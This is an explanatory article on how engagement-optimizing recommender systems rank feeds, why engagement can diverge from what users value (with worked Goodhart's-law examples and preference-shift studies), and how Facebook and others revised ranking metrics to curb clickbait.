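# Engagement Optimization in Recommender Systems and How Platforms Revised Their Ranking Metrics

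## How a feed is ranked and what its metrics measure

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a very large stock. These systems order the posts on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter) and the videos on YouTube and TikTok. Most of the large ones rely on engagement optimization, which means they predict what a user will do with each item and put the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or spending time watching. Platforms chose these actions because they can count them and because people who act on many items tend to come back. But users may not be glad afterwards that they clicked on something, and since 2012 the large platforms have changed what they count several times, often after finding that the old measure rewarded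 things they had not meant to reward.

Early social feeds were chronological, showing the newest posts from followed accounts first with little or no ranking. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* gives two reasons why platforms gave them up: the number of posts grows while a user's free time does not, and anyone who wants an audience can stay at the top by posting constantly. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, cites Instagram's report that users missed 70 percent of the posts in their feeds before it began ranking them in 2016.

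### From millions of posts to one screen

X's "For You" feed is a convenient example because X has published much of the code behind it. When someone opens the app, X's servers load that person's recent activity and list of followed accounts. According to the description of the code that X (2026) released in May, candidate posts then come from two sources. The first is a store of recent posts from accounts the person follows. The second is a search model for everyone else's posts, which turns the user and every post into lists of numbers and returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from a blocked or muted account.

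The remaining candidates go to the ranker, the model that scores them for one user and orders the feed by score. For each post, X's ranker estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. Eleven count in the post's favour, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author. The other four count against it: marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author, and reporting it. A formula combines the fifteen probabilities into one score. X then lowers the scores of repeat appearances by the same author, sorts the list, takes the top posts, and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's analysis of the August 2026 code, reports that a few thousand candidates are reduced to 50 posts, 35 of which appear in the feed. The other fifteen are spares in case the last check removes any.

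Ranking happens in stages because a large model cannot score every post on the platform in the time a user is willing to wait. A faster, less precise step first narrows the pool. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) puts the number of candidates left after this step at about 500 on a large platform, and found the same basic design at Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Instagram's late-stage ranker scores a few hundred candidates per request, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), by the Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes LinkedIn's ranker, which predicts, among other things, whether a member will "contribute" (like, comment or share) and whether the member will linger on a post beyond a set time, which varies with the type of post.

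The ranker makes its predictions from records of past behaviour, without being given any assessment of a post's worth. In Narayanan's account, it in effect predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts.

### The value function

The formula that combines the predictions is the value function, usually a weighted sum of predicted actions. Engineers also say "value model". If p is the predicted probability of an action and w the weight the platform gives that action, then

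score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a platform that counts only likes, replies and saves is choosing which of three posts to put at the top of one user's feed. The numbers here are invented. A like has weight 1, a reply 2 and a save 3, so the first post scores 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.25.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(save) | Score, reply weight 2 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
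| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Guide to mending a bicycle | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Political quarrel | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

With a reply weight of 2, the feed ranks the photo first, the guide second and the quarrel last. Raising the weight to 5 moves the quarrel to first place. It passes the guide at a weight of 3.2 and the photo at 3.6. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both columns. A more accurate ranker would not determine which order is better, because the platform makes that judgement when it sets the weights.

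If reports have a weight of −100, and there is one chance in a thousand that this user will report the quarrel and none that they will report the other two, the quarrel loses 0.1, drops to 0.25 and is last again. Real negative weights are also large because they multiply small probabilities. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the working weights that X published on 13 August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for a report. Readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note to correct them. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted, and a like is on average more than a thousand times as probable as a report.

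These weights change often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows X's public code, records five successive weights for "not interested", from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 some time after early November. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, it left the weights out. Narayanan explained in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute that engineers adjust them too often to keep them in the code, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

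Besides engagement, value functions include quality signals, which are scores for an item that do not depend on who views it, such as a clickbait or trustworthiness score. A platform can demote an item with a bad quality score, which means lowering its ranking score so that fewer people see it, without removing it. Platforms demote borderline content in particular, which comes close to breaking their rules but does not break them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, notes that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments on top of the core sum.

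### How platforms test a change

A platform runs an A/B test to see whether a new weight improves the feed. It randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one the new version and keeps the other on the old one, then compares their behavior. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change.

Ranking experiments need very large groups of users because the differences between versions are tiny. In the Instagram experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, each version went to 3 percent of traffic and the engineers compared results over seven days. They could measure sessions (separate visits to the app) to within about 0.02 percent, and the largest gain in sessions they report from adding a single term to the value function was 0.067 percent. Comparing many metrics at once also produces false positives. Their six experiments involved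 270 comparisons, of which about fourteen would have looked significant by chance, so they decided beforehand which metrics to use in judging each term.

A week of data can overstate or understate a change's long-run effect. Instagram added one term to its ranking formula after it raised sessions by 0.066 percent. Eight weeks later, after engineers had retuned the weights around it, its contribution to sessions was indistinguishable from zero. Narayanan reports that at Facebook, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. To measure long-run effects, platforms maintain a holdout, a random group of users kept on an older or simpler system.

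Both methods miss some effects. An A/B test assumes that what happens to one user does not affect another. If a ranking change damages an election, both groups are affected alike, so comparing them does not reveal the damage. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the long-running experiments with chronological feeds measured effects on the people reading, not on the people posting.

### Four senses of "maximize"

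Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can maximize something. The common claim that a platform "maximizes engagement" can be true at one level and false at another.

| Level | What it decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What a team or the whole company aims at | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal against a holdout | Whether 6–12 months of work paid off | Change in daily active users, impressions (showings of an item) or quality |
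| Launch test | Whether to release one change, after one to two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Weight in the value function | Which post goes above which | Predicted click, predicted quality |

At the lowest level, Instagram does roughly maximize engagement, because its value function is a weighted sum of engagement predictions. But its engineers tune those weights to raise a few top-level metrics. For five of the six terms in their experiments, the main metric was sessions, which they treat as the best available proxy for daily active users. Instagram launched the sixth term because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.63 percent, even though it cut time spent in the feed by 0.118 percent. It approved another term because it increased time spent by 0.447 percent. The claim that Instagram maximizes time spent is therefore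 wrong about the first of those launches and roughly right about the second, and readers can't assess it without knowing which level it refers to.

### Engagement, retention, satisfaction, wellbeing

Engagement is how users respond to individual items, whereas retention is whether they keep coming back, often measured as daily or monthly active users. The two tend to rise together, which is much of the commercial case for ranking by engagement, and users whom platforms left on chronological feeds came back less. But engagement can also rise at the expense of retention, as when a notification gets a user to tap today but leads them to uninstall the app months later.

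Satisfaction is what users report when asked. An item-level survey, given to a sample of users, covers one post or video ("Is this post worth your time?"), while a user-level survey covers the whole service. YouTube lists surveys among its ranking signals, to capture "satisfaction, not just watch time". Wellbeing is broader, because it concerns how a person's life is going, and an app is only one influence on that. Someone who uses an app daily and rates every video highly can still sleep badly because of it.

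The further a measure is from recording a single tap, the harder it is to use. An internal Facebook document cited by Cunningham and colleagues describes measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". This helps explain why platforms base so many launch decisions on clicks and visits.

These measures reflect an older distinction in economics between revealed preference, which is what a user's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, enjoying it in the moment and regretting it later. The behavioural data includes the time spent on the video but not the regret. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study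 of X found a similar mismatch, with the feed treating outrage as interest. Survey answers are not necessarily more accurate, because they vary with the wording of the question. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop had often seen "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" produce quite different results. Each kind of evidence has its own errors, and platforms have far more behavioural data than survey answers.

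### Proxies and what happens to them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Narayanan points out that goals such as revenue and loyal users don't help a system decide which post to show a person at a given moment. The system can, however, record whether the person engages with each post it shows. One proxy can also stand in for another. Instagram uses predicted likes to help raise sessions, which are a proxy for daily active users, which are in turn a proxy for the value the company places on a lasting audience.

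Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. In a feed, this can happen without anyone cheating. Posts with many replies may, on average, be good conversations, but a system that selects for replies will also pick up posts that get them for other reasons, like the quarrel in the example above. People who write posts then notice what does well and can imitate it. Even a change of layout can make a proxy less accurate. Thorburn and colleagues observe that if a platform enlarges the like button, people press it more and each like becomes weaker evidence of what they value.

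Optimization strength is how hard a system selects for its proxy, through better predictions, more candidates, or control of more of the feed. All three have grown. In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a short formula that engineers wrote by hand. By about 2022, according to Brookings, its ranking model had 12 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Candidates once came mainly from friends and followed pages, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expected more than 30 percent of Facebook and Instagram feeds to come from other accounts by 2023. Even strong systems can be imprecise, as Narayanan found that users engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. Whether a stronger system drives the proxy and the goal further apart is an empirical question.

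### The main changes by date

- **2012:** YouTube moves from maximizing clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time.
- **2016:** Instagram and Twitter turn from chronological feeds to ranking by predicted engagement.
- **2018:** Facebook introduces Meaningful Social Interactions, a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, reshares and similar actions.
- **2018:** Zuckerberg writes that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of Facebook's rules, the argument for demoting borderline content.
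- **2019:** YouTube engineers describe a ranker that includes predicted answers to satisfaction surveys.
- **2020:** Facebook cuts the weight of a reshare from 30 times that of a like to 1.5 times.
- **2021:** Facebook stops raising political posts on the strength of predicted comments and shares.
- **2023:** Twitter becomes the first major platform to publish its engagement weights.
- **2026:** X publishes the working weights of its newer, AI-based ranker.

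## Why maximizing engagement can part from what users value

People engage with a post partly because they value it and partly for other reasons, such as a striking thumbnail or an argument that is hard to stay out of. Let v be the value of a post to one user, and e the appeal it has apart from that value. Engagement is then

u = v + e

A ranker has data only on engagement, u, so it shows the user whichever of n candidate posts has the highest u. If it predicts u perfectly, any harm to the user comes from the choice of measure, and better predictions of engagement would not remove it.

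### Selection on error

Suppose that v and e are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A post picked at random then has an average v of 0. The highest of ten draws from this distribution is 1.54 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. Because u = v + e, its standard deviation is √2, so the winning post has an expected engagement of √2 × 1.54 = 2.18 with ten candidates and 4.58 with 1,000. Since v and e vary equally, each contributes half of that engagement on average.

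Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore raises both expected value and the gap between engagement and value, u − v, from 1.09 to 2.29. The user is better off even though the gap has grown, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that users are losing. But a ranker that could select on v directly would deliver an expected value of 1.54 with 10 candidates and 3.24 with 1,000, so the shortfall from this ideal grows from 0.45 to 0.95.

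The result holds even when the two standard deviations differ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with independent normal errors, the goal keeps rising as selection on the measure gets stricter, while the correlation between measure and goal among the selected items shrinks very slowly towards zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this combination "benign". In a feed, ranking by engagement would put better posts on the screen, but engagement would be a poor guide to which of those posts the user values most.

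### Appeal that runs against value

Now suppose that the posts with the most extra appeal tend to be the ones users value least. Let e have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with v. What matters is the covariance of v and u, which is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For normal variables, the expected value of the winning post is

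expected v = m × cov(v,u) / sd(u)

where m is the expected highest of n standard draws (1.54 or 3.24, as before) and sd is the standard deviation. Here cov(v,u) is the variance of v plus the covariance of v and e, or 1 + (−0.6 × 1 × 2) = −0.2. The variance of u is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so its standard deviation is 1.61. Expected value is about −0.19 with ten candidates and −0.40 with 1,000.

| Candidates | Engagement, independent appeal | Value, independent appeal | Engagement, opposed appeal | Value, opposed appeal |
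|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.48 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.04 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.23 | −0.40 |

Engagement rises in both cases, so a platform that measures only engagement would count both as progress. In the case of opposed appeal, the user would do better with a post picked at random.

Since m grows with n and a standard deviation is never negative, value falls exactly when cov(v,u) is below zero. This happens when −ρ × sd(e) is greater than sd(v), where ρ is the correlation between v and e. For value to fall, appeal must therefore be negatively correlated with value and vary more from post to post than value does. With sd(e) at 2, value falls only if the correlation is below −0.5, so at −0.4 users would still gain from the ranking. With sd(e) at 1, no correlation could make value fall. The same ratio appears in a theorem of Majka and El-Mhamdi, but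 they treat only the case in which the goal varies more than the error, where value always rises.

Evidence on the sign of cov(v,u) in real feeds is mixed. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, many participants reported negative correlations between engagement and quality scores, and some found them stronger for political and health posts. Quality scores measure what a platform considers good, which may not be what a user values, so these correlations don't establish that cov(v,u) is negative, the condition for value to decline. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* distinguishes clickbait and scams, which drive people away, from "sensitive" material such as nudity and partisan speech, which attracts them and which they often say they like. Engagement-ranked feeds also have higher retention, which is hard to reconcile with a negative cov(v,u) across a whole feed unless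 return visits are a poor sign of value too. Creators' choices also affect the sign. In the model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), content that uses more tricks also tends to be better. Value therefore seems more likely to fall for particular kinds of post than for everything a platform shows.

With normal distributions, expected value either rises throughout or falls throughout as selection gets stricter. Heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme far more often than normally distributed ones, can make it rise and then fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example where value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, expected value first rises, then eventually falls back to that of an unselected item. This happens because a fairly high score usually belongs to a good item, but an enormous score almost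 always comes from an enormous error, which is unrelated to value.

In that case users lose only the gains from ranking. The loss can be unlimited if the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors, even when the errors average zero at every level of value. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how strict selection can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, choosing more narrowly than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows a few dozen posts out of a few thousand selects about 1 percent. Engagement may or may not have errors of this kind, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring real tails as future work.

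### Changing the user

So far v has been fixed, but what people see can change what they like. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the recommender has shown, and a designer who underestimates this drift when testing 100,000 settings. Test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across the settings. But the setting with the highest test score (61,099) gave a true satisfaction of only 986, while another setting would have given 56,539.

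A recommender can also score better because its users change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it has learned more about its users, or because its choices have made them easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news site to study the second possibility. At each step a simulated user arrives, a small neural network picks the type of article for the top slot, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a type of article always increases the user's interest in it, and users who like the top article return more often. The researchers first trained the network in the ordinary way. Then they added an outer loop that ran 20 copies side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate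 fifth. Accuracy improved faster with the loop, but users' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed sooner. An outer loop can favour a copy whose earlier choices made its audience more predictable, even if each copy is trained only for accuracy on the current click.

Krueger and colleagues stress that users drift in this simulation "by construction". They found that the outer loop increased this drift only among networks with accuracy above 60 percent. Below that level, the outer loop was associated with less drift. A platform that keeps whichever ranker wins a test lasting weeks is running a similar loop, though the simulation is too simple to show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

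*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two rankers. One was myopic, maximizing engagement at the current step, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement over a series of steps. The simulated users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers then rescored the chosen items by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed on a random feed.

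| Ranker | Engagement | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one by concentrating users' tastes in one region, but what users then chose was worth nothing by their original tastes. The myopic ranker shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes reduced the long-horizon ranker's engagement by about 30 percent and reversed both the concentration of tastes and the loss of value by users' original tastes.

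The experiment shows that the incentive can matter, but not that it does on any platform. All the users started with similar tastes, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the ranker could do better by shifting users toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that real users may behave differently. Judging results by users' starting tastes also counts it as a bad outcome when a recommendation leads someone to love opera, though few people would call that harm. Carroll and colleagues accept that a feed should not try to keep its users' tastes fixed, and they treat a large shift as a reason to investigate.

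### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even people with fixed tastes can have conflicting desires. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees the bowl empty may refill it when the guest was hoping it would be taken away. In their model, the platform aims only to make users happy, but it still misjudges what they want because it relies on how long they stay.

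Kleinberg and colleagues model each visit as a sequence of items. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, who moves on to the next item without stopping to think. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while still interested, and remains interested after each item with probability q, the content's "span". For each item, the user gives up W, the value of spending that time on something else.

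A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table applies the formulas to invented feeds, with v = 3 and W = 1.

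| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer | 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Some of each | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

Three of these changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles its value to the user, one halves it and one raises it by a quarter. More data on visit lengths would not always distinguish these cases. The "more moreish" and "some of each" feeds have the values of p and q swapped, and the formula for items per visit treats p and q alike. The full distribution of visit lengths is also the same for both feeds, although one is worth 2 to the user and the other 5.

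The last row shows the outcome when a platform can adjust only moreishness and chooses the longest visits. Engagement climbs steadily until the visit is worth nothing to the user, and any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and it would appear in the data as a sudden loss of some of the most engaged users. Users quit at this point only because the model assumes they judge correctly what a visit will be worth. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

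More moreish content can be better for users, since what is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 2p as p increases from the starting point, net value grows from 4 to 5 at p = 1/2, then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, while engagement keeps rising. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value when the impulsive self plays no part. A series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest longer than a single short one that would have answered the question. With p at 0, lowering v from 3 to 1.5 and raising q from 1/2 to 4/5 lengthens the visit from 2 items to 5 but reduces its value from 4 to 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or combine longer span with lower value per item. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable,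 maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value.

In the model, users' real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. This is a moral assumption, and someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification could reject it.

### Whether surveys are any better

Platforms can survey users instead of relying on behaviour, which can mislead, but the answers may be no better a guide to what users value. Answers depend on the wording of the question, and people may give the one that reflects well on them. Platforms can ask about only a few of the items people view, so they must predict the remaining answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the actual responses. A ranker that selects on predicted answers is therefore using a proxy with errors of its own. If a feed has changed a user's tastes, the user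 may also sincerely approve of that feed.

Behaviour isn't a clean record of preference either. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people were shown. An imperfect survey can still be useful as long as its errors differ from the errors in engagement. In the case of independent appeal, averaging engagement with a second signal whose error is equally large but unrelated raises the expected value of the top-ranked post among 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.65.

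A weak signal can matter even more when appeal is negatively related to value. Suppose predicted survey answers had a correlation of only 0.2 with value. Choosing the best of 1,000 posts by those predictions would give an expected value of 0.65, compared with −0.40 for choosing by engagement. If appeal were independent of value, the predictions would still give 0.65, but engagement would give 2.29. How much weight surveys deserve therefore depends on how engagement and value are related on a given platform, which a modest survey can help establish. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using surveys to find out where engagement is a reliable guide to value, so that the platform can then use its much larger stock of behavioural data.

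*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a way to infer from many behaviours whether a user valued an item. The analyst must use judgement to choose an "anchor" variable that ties the model to value. The model then learns how strongly each behaviour, or combination of behaviours, indicates that the user valued the item. The paper does not use engagement to evaluate the result, since that would assume that engagement reflects value.

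### What to look for in the data

Clicks and minutes measure engagement, while survey ratings measure value, so the size of the gap between them depends on the common scale chosen to compare them. It is easier to test whether value has fallen, because the direction in which ratings move doesn't depend on that scale.

One test is to show people a random sample of posts and ask them to rate each one. If appeal is independent of value, posts with higher predicted engagement should get better ratings on average, and a stronger engagement ranker should raise ratings, though by less than a ranker that selected on value. If appeal has a strong enough negative correlation with value, ratings should fall as predicted engagement rises, and a stronger engagement ranker should lower them. With heavy-tailed errors, ratings may fall only among the posts with the highest predicted engagement, and an overall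 correlation could hide this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets the platform's algorithm selected for them.

The sample has to be random because studying only posts that a ranker has already selected can give the wrong answer, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. When a feed ranks by both quality and engagement, a low-quality post gets in only if its predicted engagement is high. Quality and engagement can then appear negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

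A single survey would not detect whether the feed had changed users' tastes, because they would rate it by their new tastes. A platform would need to keep a holdout group off the ranker for months, then ask both groups to rate the same posts. If the ranker is changing people's tastes, the groups' ratings should diverge, and diverge more when the ranker is trained on long-run engagement. The platform would need other evidence to decide whether the change is bad, such as what those users had earlier said they wanted.

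Moreishness should be detectable from how many people visit and when they leave. If visits get longer while fewer people open the app, the extra time is probably not making the app more worthwhile. Prompts to take a break test for moreishness more directly because they let the reflective self decide whether to stay. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, so if many leave right after a prompt, that suggests impulse was keeping them there. Ratings of whole visits can also help. In the model, ratings eventually rise with visit length if interest tends to outlast impulse (q above p), and eventually fall if impulse tends to outlast interest.

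## Ranking by clicks and the clickbait it rewarded

Readers decide whether to click on a link before they see the article, based on the headline, often a picture, and their opinion of the publisher. A click therefore reflects what a reader expected from the article, and only indirectly how much they valued it. A publisher who wants more clicks can find a better story or rewrite the headline, and rewriting the headline takes much less work.

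Clickbait spreads in a feed when enough publishers rewrite their headlines to attract clicks. In *News Feed FYI*, Facebook's El-Arini and Tang (2014) defined it as a headline that encourages people to click "without telling them much information about what they will see". These posts drew many clicks, so Facebook's ranker moved them up the feed. YouTube had similar trouble with misleading thumbnails.

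### How a headline test works

The publisher best known for such headlines was Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters". According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, one of its founders' first successes was retitling the video "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video drew 17 million views under the new title.

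Upworthy later tested its articles systematically. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of all 32,487 tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. According to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then picked the most promising. They combined these with images into "packages", about five per test on average. When a visitor requested a page, the site's software placed one randomly chosen package on it, for instance in the sidebar. The site ran only one test at a time.

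Upworthy's editors watched a dashboard showing how many people had seen and clicked each package. When they thought they had enough data, they stopped the test and chose a package to publish across the site, though not always the one with the most clicks. If none was good enough, they wrote new packages and tested again. Nieman Lab attributes much of Upworthy's early growth to testing headlines this way before promoting them on Facebook and Twitter.

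*LOLA* (2024) notes that visitors in a test saw the headline and sometimes an image, but not the article. Every headline led to the same article, so the test selected only for the headline and image. In one example from Robertson and colleagues, four headlines competed for a story about a girl who answers questions about cartoons. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" got clicks from 0.83 percent of viewers. The winner, which ended "But It Still Crushed Me" and mentioned neither the girl nor the cartoons, got clicks from 1.10 percent.

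Single tests were also noisy. The archive's totals average out to about 3,600 viewers and 54 clicks per package. Chance alone would often move the click count by seven in either direction, so two equally good packages could easily finish ten clicks apart. An editor who chose the top package of five was choosing partly by luck, and Upworthy did not calculate in advance how many viewers a test needed. Over thousands of tests, though, luck averages out and the styles that attract clicks become visible, and other publishers copied those styles.

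### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues used the archive to measure the effect of positive and negative words in headlines. They registered their hypotheses before receiving the main data, then compared 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests, using a standard dictionary to count the words of each kind. Because the headlines in each test were for the same story, the comparison separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the story.

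In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative to the average click rate of 1.39 percent, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42 percent, or three more clicks for every 10,000 viewers. This increase is far too small to detect in one Upworthy test, but a publisher with hundreds of millions of impressions would gain from it. Words expressing sadness also raised click rates, while words expressing joy lowered them. Words expressing fear lowered them too, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They found no clear effect for anger.

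The result applies to wording and clicks at one unusual site. The visitors were already on Upworthy's site, many of them having just followed a link from social media. The archive has no data on how people felt after reading, and Robertson and colleagues say that a preference for negative headlines does not mean readers felt worse. Negative words are not necessarily misleading either, since some stories are sad.

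Part of the data is also flawed. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, Upworthy's web cache seems to have served one package at a time to everyone, so assignment was not fully random. The archive's maintainers issued a correction in 2024, and *TEA-Time* (2026) excludes the affected months. Robertson and colleagues published in 2023, before the correction, and their sample includes those months. The flaw would bias their estimate only if the timing of packages was related to their wording, but a reanalysis without those months would be more reliable.

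### Facebook's countermeasures, 2013 to 2017

Facebook made its first relevant change in August 2013, when it added a quality signal for posts from Pages, the accounts that publishers and other organizations run. *Showing More High Quality Content* (Kacholia, 2013) describes a survey of thousands of users, with questions such as whether they would trust the source and whether a post was trying to "game" the feed by asking for likes. Engineers used the answers to train a model with more than a thousand inputs, including how often people hid a Page's posts and whether its followers also followed other well-regarded Pages. In a one-week test on 21 million users, people interacted more with the posts the model favoured and hid fewer stories overall.

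The model targeted memes and pleas for likes. A story with a teasing headline could still do well if people liked and shared it, and Kacholia advised publishers to keep making good content and to "optimize for engagement and reach". Upworthy grew from 6 million visitors that August to 14 million in November, according to figures from the analytics company comScore reported in Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*.

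In December 2013 Facebook began trying to distinguish "high quality" articles from meme photos on other websites, because users said in surveys that they preferred the articles. Kacholia and Ji (2013) explain in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* that Facebook also began paying more attention to how often people clicked on articles on their phones. They did not mention headlines that withhold information, which counting clicks could have favored.

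In August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to reduce clickbait. When El-Arini and Tang's team asked users what they preferred, 80 percent of the time users chose headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. The ranker had been counting clicks, so Facebook added two signals about what people did after clicking. The first was whether they stayed away for a while or came straight back. The second was how many people liked, commented on or shared a link compared with how many clicked on it.

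An invented example shows how counting readers who come straight back can reverse a ranking based on clicks. Of 1,000 people who see a teasing headline, 100 click and 80 come straight back. A plain headline gets 50 clicks, and ten of those readers come straight back. The teaser gets twice as many clicks, but only 20 of its readers stay, compared with 40 for the plain headline.

Both signals caught articles that disappointed people, whatever their headlines, but they also had false positives. Digiday pointed out that a publisher who delivers the news in a few seconds would look like one who had tricked the reader. The second signal would count against an article on debt or illness that people found useful but did not want to discuss in front of friends. A vague headline could also pass if the page it linked to took long enough to read.

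Two years later, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) reported that the update had helped but Pages were still relying on clickbait. Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016) reported that Facebook was receiving thousands of complaints a day about it. This time Facebook looked at the wording of headlines. A team labelled tens of thousands of them as clickbait if they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated what it said. Software then found phrases common in those headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook demoted links from Pages and websites that consistently posted such headlines, and ended the demotion once they stopped posting them.

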